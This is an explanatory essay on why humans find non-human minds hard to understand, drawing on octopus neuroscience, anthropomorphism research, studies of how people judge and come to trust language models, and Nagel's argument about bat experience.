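# Human Cognitive Limits and the Understanding of Non-Human Minds

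## What does it mean for a mind to be hard to reason about?

People spend much of their lives predicting what other minds will do. Most of those minds belong to other people, who have roughly the same bodies, senses and wants. Philosophers, biologists and, more recently, AI researchers have asked how well this skill works on different kinds of minds, such as those of bats and octopuses, or computer systems that write and plan. Some attribute the difficulty of understanding such minds to bad habits, while others hold that humans can never understand some of them. The dispute is harder to follow than it should be because people use "understand" for several different achievements and "cannot" for several different kinds of failure.

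### Basic terms

Here, a mind is a system whose behaviour we can usefully explain by what it perceives, represents and pursues. A dog has a mind in this sense, because we can explain its scratching at the door by its wanting to go out. A thermostat barely qualifies, since "it switches on below 19 degrees" already describes everything it does. The definition covers both animals and machines, and it leaves open whether a system is conscious, meaning whether it feels like anything to be that system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in reviewing how people attribute minds to AI. People may attribute planning and self-control to a thing without also attributing pain and pleasure to it.

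Agency is the capacity to act in ways that are well explained by goals. When a chess program gives up a knight to capture a queen, a spectator who knows it plays to win can understand the move without reading its code.

A concept is a way of grouping things that a mind can reuse in new thoughts. Someone who has the concept of debt can apply it to money, favours and lost sleep. A word is a public label for a concept, but a person can have a concept without a separate word for it. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue. English speakers can call both "blue", but they can still tell a pale sky from a navy coat. Abstraction means leaving out detail so that one description fits many cases. A metro map leaves out distances and streets but keeps the order of the stations, so it works well for changing trains but is little use for walking.

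A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, trained further to act as an assistant. Given the words "the capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all intellectual work at or above the level of skilled humans. The same system could, for example, draft a contract and design a drug trial.

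A neural representation is a pattern inside a brain or a neural network that tracks some feature of the world or the input and affects what the system does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) gives the standard example from Word2Vec, an early program that turned every word into a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". The geometry of the numbers contained this relation even though nobody had programmed in a rule about royalty.

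### Four kinds of understanding

Understanding a mind can mean predicting what it will do, explaining how it does it, having concepts that fit it, or imagining what its experience is like. The octopus is a good test case for all four. Its last common ancestor with humans lived more than twice as long ago as the first dinosaurs, and an article in Scientific American describes octopuses and their relatives as "probably the closest we will come to meeting an intelligent alien".

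Much of the octopus's strangeness lies in its nervous system. It has over 500 million neurons, a number more typical of vertebrates such as dogs. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) puts 350 million of them in the arms, 120 to 180 million in the optic lobes, which process vision, and only 45 to 50 million in the central brain. By these figures, the arms hold 60 to 68 per cent of the total, which is consistent with both the "three-fifths" that the same paper gives and the "about two-thirds" in *Octopus arm movements under constrained conditions*. The ratio of arm neurons to brain neurons is less settled. The figures above make it roughly seven to one, whereas *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2024) gives four to one, counting only the main nerve cords of the arms.

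The arms can also do a lot without the brain. Early experimenters found that the suckers of a severed arm kept gripping whatever touched them for up to three hours, and that a freshly severed arm pulled away from a needle prick much as an attached arm does.

People do best at prediction, which they can do from behaviour alone. Galoustian (2025), in *Research Characterizes Remarkable Skills of Octopus Arms in the Wild*, describes a field study in which biologists counted nearly 4,000 arm movements in 25 videos of three wild octopus species. Every arm could perform every type of action, but the front arms mostly explored and the back arms mostly moved the animal along. Someone who knows this can make a reasonable guess about which arms an octopus will put into a crevice first, without knowing anything about its neurons. But the guess depends on the setting. In the laboratory work reported in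 *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms to find and manipulate visually hidden items*, octopuses searched by touch under a dome for items they could not see. They tended to put their front arms in first, but the preference faded after that.

Octopus arm movements can also be predicted from nerve signals. In *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement*, Gedela, Radawiec and colleagues (2025) removed two arms from each of seven octopuses and put electrodes into the nerve cord. They stimulated each arm by touch or electric current, then used 16 kinds of statistical model to predict its movement from the recorded nerve spikes and the place of stimulation. The best model distinguished movement from no movement with 88.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for always guessing "movement". With three options (no movement, a sideways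 movement or a curl), the best score was 75.5 per cent against a baseline of 38. On held-out recordings, the scores fell to 83.6 and 72.7 per cent.

These successes are real but smaller than they look. Some of the accuracy came from information about where the stimulus landed, since stimulating the outer part of the arm produced movement in 94 per cent of trials. The team also seems to have used about three recordings from each trial, so near-copies of one trial may have ended up in both the training data and the test data.

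Even a perfect score would not have shown how the arm moves. The winning models combine many small yes-or-no decisions about spike counts to produce a label such as "curl". An explanation would trace the signals and show how the circuits turn them into a curl. Biologists have the outline of such an explanation. The brain appears to choose and start an action, while the arm's own circuits hold the instructions for carrying it out, so the brain only needs to aim the arm and set the speed.

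Researchers are still working out the details. Olson and colleagues found that the nerve cord of the arm divides into segments, about seven and a half for each sucker. Neighbouring segments send out different sets of nerves, so several segments must work together to cover the muscle. Olson and Ragsdale (2026), in *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System*, then traced bundles of fibres running lengthwise through the cord, which they consider strong candidates for coordinating movement over a distance. Tracing a fibre shows a route that a signal could take, but not what the signal is or when it travels.

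Octopus arms can do a great deal on their own, but the brain also controls them. Gutnick and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, tested the extent of this control by giving octopuses mazes that admitted a single arm and offered two choices. The animals learned to pick the correct side using what that arm felt, and could then do so with arms that had never been in the maze, so the learning was not confined to individual arms. The severed-arm experiments encouraged a popular picture of eight arms with minds of their own, which goes further than the evidence supports.

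Human concepts may also not fit the animal. Comparative psychologists ask whether octopuses have executive control (the ability to hold back an impulse in favour of a plan) or a theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object that psychologists made these categories for humans and now force other species into them. They point out that people ask whether crows are feathered apes but never whether humans are "bony octopuses". They propose starting from the animal's body and senses and deriving the categories from those.

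The ordinary idea of deciding to reach with one arm only partly fits an octopus. A human brain contains a map of the body, so it can direct a movement to the left arm specifically. Experimenters who stimulated the highest movement centres of the octopus brain found no such map. They produced the same movement in several arms at once but could not produce it in one chosen arm. Yet Gutnick and colleagues used mazes to show that an octopus can guide a single arm to a goal. The brain and arm must therefore somehow share the work that the human concept of deciding assigns to the brain alone.

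Other human concepts fit better. In one experiment that Carls-Diamante recounts, identically dressed handlers visited octopuses over several days, some bringing food and others poking the animals with a brush. The octopuses came to approach the feeders and to avoid or attack the pokers. "Recognises individuals" seems a fair description of this behaviour. Barton and Barrett accept calling behaviour intelligent, as long as nobody infers that the underlying process resembles ours. Inferring a lack of ability from a poor result also needs care. *NSF Workshop Report*, a 2025 review of research on animal intelligence, notes that tasks designed for land vertebrates are difficult to adapt for octopuses, so an octopus may do poorly because of the task.

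An octopus's experience is also hard to reason about. Carls-Diamante raises the possibility that each arm has a simple awareness of its own, which would raise the question of where in the octopus experience occurs. The argument, which is openly speculative, is that the arm senses and acts, and that sensing and acting are plausible marks of a mind's boundary. An essay for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, puts the chance that an octopus houses nine subjects, one for the brain and one for each arm, at no more than 2.5 per cent, a judgement that nobody has a way to check. Even if we knew the number of subjects, we would still not know what tasting a rock with a sucker is like. Carls-Diamante accepts that knowledge of a nervous system does not let us say for certain what the resulting experience would be.

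In familiar cases, too, people can have one of the four achievements without another. Anyone who has had toothache can imagine a friend's toothache without knowing which nerves carry it. People have excellent concepts for one another but still fail to predict which of their friends will divorce. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers could find a pattern inside a language model, switch it on and off, and measure how the output changes, yet have no concept for what the pattern represents. The researchers would then have prediction and part of the explanation, but not the concept. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models contain such patterns.

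### Four strengths of limit

When someone claims that humans cannot understand a certain kind of mind, the "cannot" may be weak or very strong.

In the weakest sense, a mind is hard to reason about when people have a bias about it, meaning that they tend to err in a particular direction but can correct the error with better evidence or more care. Picturing the octopus as a small person in charge of eight limbs is one such error, and picturing it as a committee of eight arms is an error in the opposite direction. The single-arm maze experiments were evidence against the committee picture. Researchers can test whether a limit is a bias by checking whether people's errors shrink after feedback.

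A shortage of capacity is harder to overcome. An octopus has eight arms that can bend at any point, with hundreds of suckers on each, and nobody can follow all that by eye or hold it in mind at once. Tools may help. Gedela and colleagues used software to track 17 points along a moving arm at around 100 frames a second, which let them study its movement despite the limits of unaided attention.

A mind can also be hard to reason about because we lack a concept, which more attention or faster software will not supply. Someone who thinks of limbs as levers with joints will misdescribe an octopus arm however long they watch. They need the concept of a muscular hydrostat, a structure without a skeleton in which muscles brace one another, so that when one group shortens another lengthens. Biologists formed that concept, and students now learn it. Biologists are still adding others, such as "suckerotopy",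 which Olson and colleagues use for the way the nerve cord preserves the spatial layout of each sucker. The test for this kind of limit is whether someone can teach the concept and the learner can then apply it to cases the teacher never mentioned.

A mind can be strange even when we have the concepts to describe it, though such strangeness is easily mistaken for a missing concept. Pierucci and colleagues point out that an AI system may far exceed human abilities, pursue goals no human intended, or produce ideas no human was likely to have, and still be entirely describable in human terms. For example, a machine that wanted to cover the Earth in solar panels would be alarming, but we could describe its goal clearly.

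The strongest claim is that human beings could never grasp some truth about a mind, however long they tried. Philosophers call this cognitive closure. The inner life of an octopus arm, if it has one, is a possible example. Nobody currently knows how to investigate it, but this does not show that nobody ever could.

People often take arguments for a weak limit as proof of a strong one. Freire and colleagues cite the neuroethicist Kathinka Evers's remark that we are, in a sense, "prisoners of our brains". The remark is based on the observation that people experience the world through models their brains construct, so their own mental life is the most convenient guide to anyone else's. That is good evidence of a bias, and perhaps of some concepts that people lack, but it doesn't show that these limits are permanent, as the word "prisoners" suggests.

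Every argument about human limits can be checked the same way, by asking which of the four strengths its premises support and for which kind of understanding. People might face a permanent barrier to imagining a mind's experience but only a shortage of capacity when predicting its behaviour. Anyone who argues for a permanent barrier has to show that correction, tools and teaching would all fail, and a list of past failures is not enough on its own to show this.

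## How do people judge other minds, and where do they go wrong?

People learn to judge minds by practising on other people. They mostly use the same methods on animals and machines, so their mistakes there depend on what these methods are and where they fail.

### Simulation and theory

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how one person understands another. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as a model. Suppose Ana wants to know how a colleague will react to losing a promotion. She imagines losing it herself, feels resentful, and expects the colleague to feel the same. She doesn't need to know how resentment works, because her own mind produces it. Nobody can predict a person's reaction by modeling their brain neuron by neuron, but someone with a similar brain can make a prediction with much less effort by imagining the same situation.

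According to theory-theory, people judge other minds by applying generalisations they have picked up since childhood. The name comes from the idea that common sense about minds is itself a theory. Someone who has never felt jealous, for example, can still know that jealous people tend to check their partners' phones. A theory can cover a mind quite unlike the theorist's own, provided somebody has worked out the right generalisations. Simulation doesn't require these generalisations, but it works only if the two minds are alike.

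People probably judge other minds both by simulating them and by applying a theory. Schroeder's *The Ordinary and Extraordinary Struggle of Social Life* describes three ways to judge another person's mind: projecting from one's own, applying a stereotype or other preconception, and inferring from what the person does and says. Projection is close to simulation, while the other two look more like applying a theory.

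People seem to start judging other minds by projecting their own. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), Epley, Keysar and colleagues proposed that people begin with their own view and adjust it in steps until it seems plausible for the other person. If so, they will tend to stop early, with an answer too close to their own view. In experiments consistent with this, participants took longer to answer that someone else would see a thing differently than to answer that the person would see it the same way. Their estimates were closer to their own view under time pressure and further from it when they had an incentive to be accurate.

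Schroeder also recounts an experiment with a set of boxes, some of which only the participant could see into. A "director" asked the participant to move "the smallest truck", but the smallest truck the participant could see was hidden from the director. About half the children (51 per cent) reached for it, as did 21 per cent of the adults. Adults made the mistake more often when they had something else to think about or had a smaller working memory, the store of items a person can hold and manipulate at once. Van Boven et al. describe the same sequence in judgements about emotion, where people first estimate how they themselves would feel in a situation and then allow for ways the other person differs from them.

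Effort and incentives reduce this error, so it counts as a bias rather than a permanent limit. But the task in these experiments is fairly easy, because the participant and the director differ only in what they can see, and the participant knows it. When another mind differs in what it wants or how it thinks, a person has to discover the difference before adjusting for it.

### Minds in triangles and chatbots

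People also see minds in things that have none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. As Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* recounts, they asked the first group of students only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, while all the others described living beings, usually people.

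Heider and Simmel asked a second group what kind of person each shape was. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a page for a psychology class, 97 per cent of this group in 1944 described the big triangle as aggressive or a bully, and 75 per cent described the disc as timid or frightened. These often-repeated figures are weaker evidence than the first group's stories, because the question prompted the students to treat the shapes as people.

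Freire and colleagues review an evolutionary explanation, from research on religion, for why people anthropomorphise (attribute human traits to something non-human). Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush, so our ancestors may have done better by seeing agents too readily. This might explain the general tendency, but it doesn't explain why people anthropomorphise more on some occasions than on others.

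Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo tried to explain that variation with three factors in *On seeing human* (2007). The first is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit the case. The second is the wish to understand and predict what is going on, which is why people attribute a temperament to a car that starts only on some mornings. The third is the desire for company. Lonelier people, for example, tend to describe their pets in more human terms.

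A chatbot scores high on all three. It produces fluent language, which until recently only people did, its behaviour is hard to predict, and some companies sell it as a companion. Even in the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot built by Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding based on very shallow cues. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind human-sounding text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They warn that knowing the speaker is a program may not dispel the impression. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes the response as automatic and says that technical experts have it too.

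The way language models are presented also affects which mental capacities people attribute to them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented the models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video.

### The twin-context argument

A student who calls a triangle a bully will admit, if asked, that it is a piece of cardboard. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about how to make AI systems try to do what people want, has described a difficulty that would remain even if people stopped telling such stories.

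The argument starts with how two people understand each other. A coffee cup means much the same to both of them, so each can make sense of what the other does with it. The implications of any element of a mind, such as a goal, a concept or a skill, depend on the rest of that mind. The goal of going to the shop leads someone to look for their keys and check the time because of everything else they know and can do. Another person understands this goal by having a similar goal in a similar mental context, which leads to similar further thoughts. Nobody has a good explicit account of how the context gives the goal its effects, but people don't need one to understand each other this way.

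An AI system could be as capable as a person but work differently inside. Something in it may look like a familiar goal but lead to different thoughts and actions, because the system around it is different. A person who imagines having that goal themselves will predict the wrong consequences.

People can fall back on familiarity with the system's behaviour, but this gives only shallow generalisations. These tend to fail once the system's abilities grow or it applies them to new kinds of problem, and a mind that becomes powerful will probably go through many such changes. The front-arm habit of wild octopuses, which held only partly in the laboratory, is a small example. People can also try to understand the unfamiliar machinery explicitly, but this is slow even for kinds of thinking they share, and here they would have to do it entirely from outside.

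Benson-Tilsen allows several exceptions. Familiarity with a system's behaviour may be enough if its circumstances never change much. People may also share some of the system's machinery, and could then follow that part of its thinking in new situations. Some behaviour may be constrained no matter what produces it. A proof has to be valid whoever finds it, and similar constraints may apply to law, negotiation and the steps that help with almost any goal. He treats likeness to humans as a matter of degree, and leaves open the possibility that a system could be easy to understand without working like a person.

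The inference from different machinery to different contexts is the step most open to doubt. A language model is trained on human writing, so its concept of a coffee cup may connect to its other concepts in roughly the way ours does, even if its computations look nothing like a brain's. We would need experiments to find out whether it does.

The essay *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* argues that people read human motives with the same ability that makes them see motives in the weather and the stock market, so weakening that ability would only replace one kind of error with another. A commenter replied, in line with theory-theory, that people can learn about motives from examples, without any special ability. In the commenter's example, a new factory worker hears a colleague say that a machine is "flooping", and after a few weeks associates the word with a certain noise, a loose belt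 and a slipped gear. The word is usable despite some edge cases, and an alien could learn "wants to take a walk" the same way.

The essay's answer was that motives, unlike objects such as doorknobs, are interpretations, and that behaviour does not settle which interpretation is right. Someone who loses at chess may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose, and the moves fit both. On this view, even knowing the whole algorithm someone runs would not let us separate what they want from how well they pursue it.

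The commenter seems right about everyday prediction, which needs only a concept that works in the usual cases. The reply is weaker against Benson-Tilsen, who worries about what happens when a system moves outside those cases.

### The space of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, gives a more general reason to expect other minds to be strange. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, he imagines a map of every possible mind. All humans occupy a tiny dot on it, because they share one brain architecture and members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ too much. The term "artificial intelligence" covers almost everything outside the dot. He compares the term to "a word for everything that isn't a duck" and concludes that asking what AIs will be like is a trick question.

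The argument then counts possible minds. A description *n* bits long can take 2ⁿ different forms, so a trillion bits could specify about 2 to the power of a trillion minds. Each of these minds is a chance for a claim about all of them to be false, and for a claim about at least one of them to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument with a billion two-way design choices, and adds that it does not rule out claims about what most minds are like.

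Counting possible minds is a good guard against claims about every mind, but it teaches us very little about the minds people will actually meet. Vastly more possible books are gibberish than readable, yet bookshops stock the readable ones. Similarly, developers train AI systems on human text and keep the ones people find useful, which selects a small and unusual subset of possible minds.

Yudkowsky's example of experts making this mistake comes from evolutionary biology. In the middle of the twentieth century, some biologists expected competition between groups to favour restraint. They reasoned that groups whose members limited their own breeding would not exhaust their food, and so would outlast groups that bred freely. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade selected between groups of flour beetles in the laboratory, using those with the smallest populations to found the next generation.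 The beetles evolved to eat more of one another's eggs and larvae, not to limit their breeding. Cannibalism keeps numbers down just as well as restraint does, but the biologists had not thought of it because it isn't what a decent person would suggest. Their mistake is more striking because natural selection is not a mind at all.

An early objection to Yudkowsky was that "do not assume that others are like you" is too general to guide anyone. A general warning about bias can only make people less sure of everything. But people who learn that their judgement is poor when they are drunk can distrust it then and rely on it the rest of the time. A useful warning would specify which features of other minds people are likely to get wrong.

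Benson-Tilsen thinks people can learn not to expect fear or wishful thinking from a machine, but are more easily misled by abstract assumptions. For example, they might assume that a machine will plan by sketching a promising outline and then refining it, when that too may just be how humans plan.

### The opposite error

People who try to avoid anthropomorphism may end up denying abilities that a system has. Comparative psychologists have long leaned this way on purpose. Morgan's canon, which C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s, is the rule that they should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. It was a sensible response to sentimental stories about clever dogs, but a researcher who always prefers the lower explanation will be wrong whenever the animal does use the higher faculty. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the refusal to see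 human-like traits in animals "anthropodenial".

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a similar error about machines. They distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A student who knows the material can fail an exam through nerves, and one who doesn't can pass by cheating. Researchers on language models are quick to suspect that a model with a good score lacks the competence being tested, but Millière and Rathkopf think they are much slower to suspect that a model with a bad score has it.

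People can misjudge another mind by overlooking an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The form of a test can also matter. Hu and Frank found that models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was more grammatical than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences.

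Other obstacles arise from how a model computes its answer. A model may fail a problem when it must answer immediately, but solve it when it can write out the steps first. A small network that has learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic can still give wrong answers because answers it memorised earlier in training interfere.

Critics may also dismiss a model's success because the model does not do the task as humans do. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They argue that if a network has learned a general procedure for addition, it can add, even if no human adds that way. They care about how general and flexible the procedure is, so a giant table of memorised sums, which could not handle a new sum, would not count.

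They consider the objection that human thought is the right yardstick, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human text. They reply that human abilities are a good starting point but should not be a requirement. If the definition of an ability includes how brains carry it out, no computer could have it, whatever experiments showed. They also note the related mistake of "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for combining a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also considers it anthropocentric bias to hold models to standards that people would not meet.

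This defence of machines is risky because it can be used to excuse any failure. Language models of a few years ago could complete analogies between strings of letters, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. They did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which those models did badly, so the test had measured counting. The scores alone are consistent with both explanations. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking inside the model to see whether the failure comes from the same parts that produce its successes.

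### What people expect of language models

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. They asked people how likely a model was to get a certain question right, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, on questions from 79 tasks that included law, arithmetic and moral reasoning.

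For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their judgement. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn to predict them. In both BERT's predictions and the survey answers, people reacted more to a wrong answer than to a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted expectations with the actual performance of eight models. When all answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from zero to one, while the worst model scored 0.466. GPT-4 came last when they weighted errors for a cautious user who wants 99 per cent confidence before relying on a model. They concluded that more capable models can produce false confidence. Llama-2 70B had worked out an economic quantity correctly, which led people to expect that it could do basic arithmetic, but it failed.

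The result for cautious users is fragile. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so GPT-4 came last by a small margin. BERT predicted people's expectations, and the original survey had asked about unnamed models, so nobody in the study was deciding whether to trust GPT-4. All eight models are also long out of date. The method and the finding that people generalise in predictable ways are the study's lasting contributions.

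Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested more directly whether people project from humans to machines. They measured how many people failed each of 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people, and its errors were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. For each additional percentage point of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of success by about 0.65 points when predicting a person and 0.32 points when predicting ChatGPT. This looks a lot like starting from the human case and adjusting too little, since the correct figure for ChatGPT was about zero.

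They also took failure on an easy problem as an especially bad sign and success on a hard one as an especially good sign. This is reasonable when judging people, because someone who cannot add probably cannot do calculus either.

The same thing happened outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents real answers from the chatbot that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some were mistakes a human might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were further off, more like answering that question by recommending baby food. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39 per cent chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent after the more human ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so people were turning down a good tool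 because its mistakes were unfamiliar.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers an explanation that fits Benson-Tilsen's argument. Current AI systems lack some of the processes behind human performance, such as monitoring one's own thinking, so people's intuitions about how skill at one task carries over to another are badly wrong. People may also judge too coarsely. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tendency to decide that a model either can or cannot do something.

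People also have trouble judging whether a single answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. They first measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the standard explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. People also did worse than the models when the ratings were compared with the share of answers that were right. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they were overconfident. Longer explanations made people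 more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Bad mind-reading does not fully explain these errors. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and the standard explanations often sounded equally sure whether the model's own probability was high or low. When the explanations included phrases such as "I am not sure", people lowered their ratings. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, both the overconfidence and the trouble telling right answers from wrong ones shrank. The model's usual wording left out information it had about its own reliability.

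### Does experience help?

Experience reduces these errors, sometimes quickly, but mainly when people learn immediately whether the machine was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots, each followed by an AI's guess about which colour had more dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told the answer, 50 times over. Each colour had the same number of dots and the AI was right half the time, so only the confidence score could help participants judge. For some participants the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and for others high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

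| Type of AI confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

An ideal observer could have reached 97 per cent. Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If *c* is the confidence the AI reports and *v* is the chance of being right that a person privately gives it, then

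log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is how much weight they give to the AI's confidence. After each trial, both numbers shift in proportion to the person's surprise, which is the gap between *v* and the outcome. People began with an average *b* of 0.60, which amounts to treating "50 per cent sure" as about 65 per cent. They also began with a positive *w*, since they assumed that a confident AI is more likely to be right.

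When the AI was overconfident, people only had to trust it less. When the score was reversed, they had to read it backwards, which meant making *w* negative. In that group, 44 per cent did not learn to use the score, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups. Those who learned averaged a *w* of −2.15. The others ended up near zero, which means they learned to ignore the score but not to reverse it.

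Advisers are harder to judge in real conversations, because they can argue. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics and probability, then had them discuss five with a language model. The researchers told the model to defend the correct answer every time with some participants and a wrong answer every time with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful model 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

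Trust in the models generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In another of the experiments, participants went along with language models 83 per cent of the time and with human advisers 65 per cent of the time. Someone who uses the same assistant for a year might do better than participants did in five conversations. But a person who asks for medical or legal advice may not learn for months whether it was good, if ever.

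Immediate feedback does not always correct projection, either. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or to an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were better at the easy problems (78 per cent against 66) and the AI was far better at the hard ones (66 per cent against 23), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. Many people concluded that the AI was better overall and gave it every problem. Similarly, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they were not. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) proposes that people learn what a tool can do from fewer observations when its strengths and weaknesses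 match their expectations.

Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how the AI looked. About half of the 117 participants used a version that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and the rest used a plain "black box". In the chatbot group, 34 per cent ended up giving the AI everything, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. In the black-box group, 73 per cent settled on the best policy, compared with 55 per cent in the chatbot group.

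## Can we know what it is like to be a bat, or a machine?

People who misjudge whether a chatbot can do arithmetic usually improve with enough feedback, but nobody can give them feedback on their guesses about how a hunting bat feels. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made the best-known argument that people cannot learn what such an experience is like by imagining it.

### Nagel's argument

Nagel (1974) proposed in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. "What it is like" here means how things are for the organism, not what being that organism resembles. He chose bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, yet most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, detecting the echoes of their own high-frequency shrieks.

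Nagel's first premise is that every experience belongs to a point of view. Many individuals can share a type of point of view, so he does not mean that experiences are private. One person can know what another's toothache is like, but only if they are similar enough for one to take up the other's point of view. The more they differ, the less they will succeed. Nagel thinks, for example, that he could not fully grasp the experience of a person born deaf and blind.

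Nagel argues that imagination cannot show us what it is like to be a creature very different from ourselves, because it draws on our own experience. He can try to picture having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. At best, this tells him what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

Science doesn't offer an obvious way round this, because it makes progress by removing points of view from its descriptions. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge. The flash is only how lightning appears to creatures that see, so leaving it out can bring us closer to what lightning is. But to understand a bat's experience, we need to know how it appears to the bat, so a description that leaves out the bat's point of view takes us further from understanding it.

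Nagel concludes that we can form only a schematic idea of a bat's experience. We can say that bats feel some kind of pain and hunger, and that sonar lets them perceive the space ahead of them in three dimensions. But their experience also has a specific character that we cannot conceive, so there are probably facts that no human language can express. He suggests that anyone who finds this absurd imagine Martians who cannot conceive of human experience. The Martians would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human, and we know this because we are human.

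Nagel's conclusions are more limited than people often claim. He takes it for granted that bats have experiences, and he says it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, is false. He thinks we may have evidence that physicalism is true without understanding how it could be. In his example, someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a safe and later finds a butterfly there. That person has good reason to believe that the caterpillar became the butterfly, without knowing how.

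Nagel explains in a footnote that merely forming an idea of what it is like to be a bat requires taking up the bat's point of view, and that someone who can do this only roughly will get a rough idea. He denies that his point is that we cannot know what it is like. He says that a full understanding "may" be permanently out of reach. His argument supports a limit on what people can imagine now but does not prove that no future theory could do better.

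### How much science can reveal

The philosopher Kathleen Akins thought that Nagel gave up on science too early. In *A bat without qualities?* (1993), she argues that nobody can tell in advance what science will reveal, including whether it could describe the shading of an experience as well as its structure. People who feel sure that it could describe only the structure are judging before the research is done.

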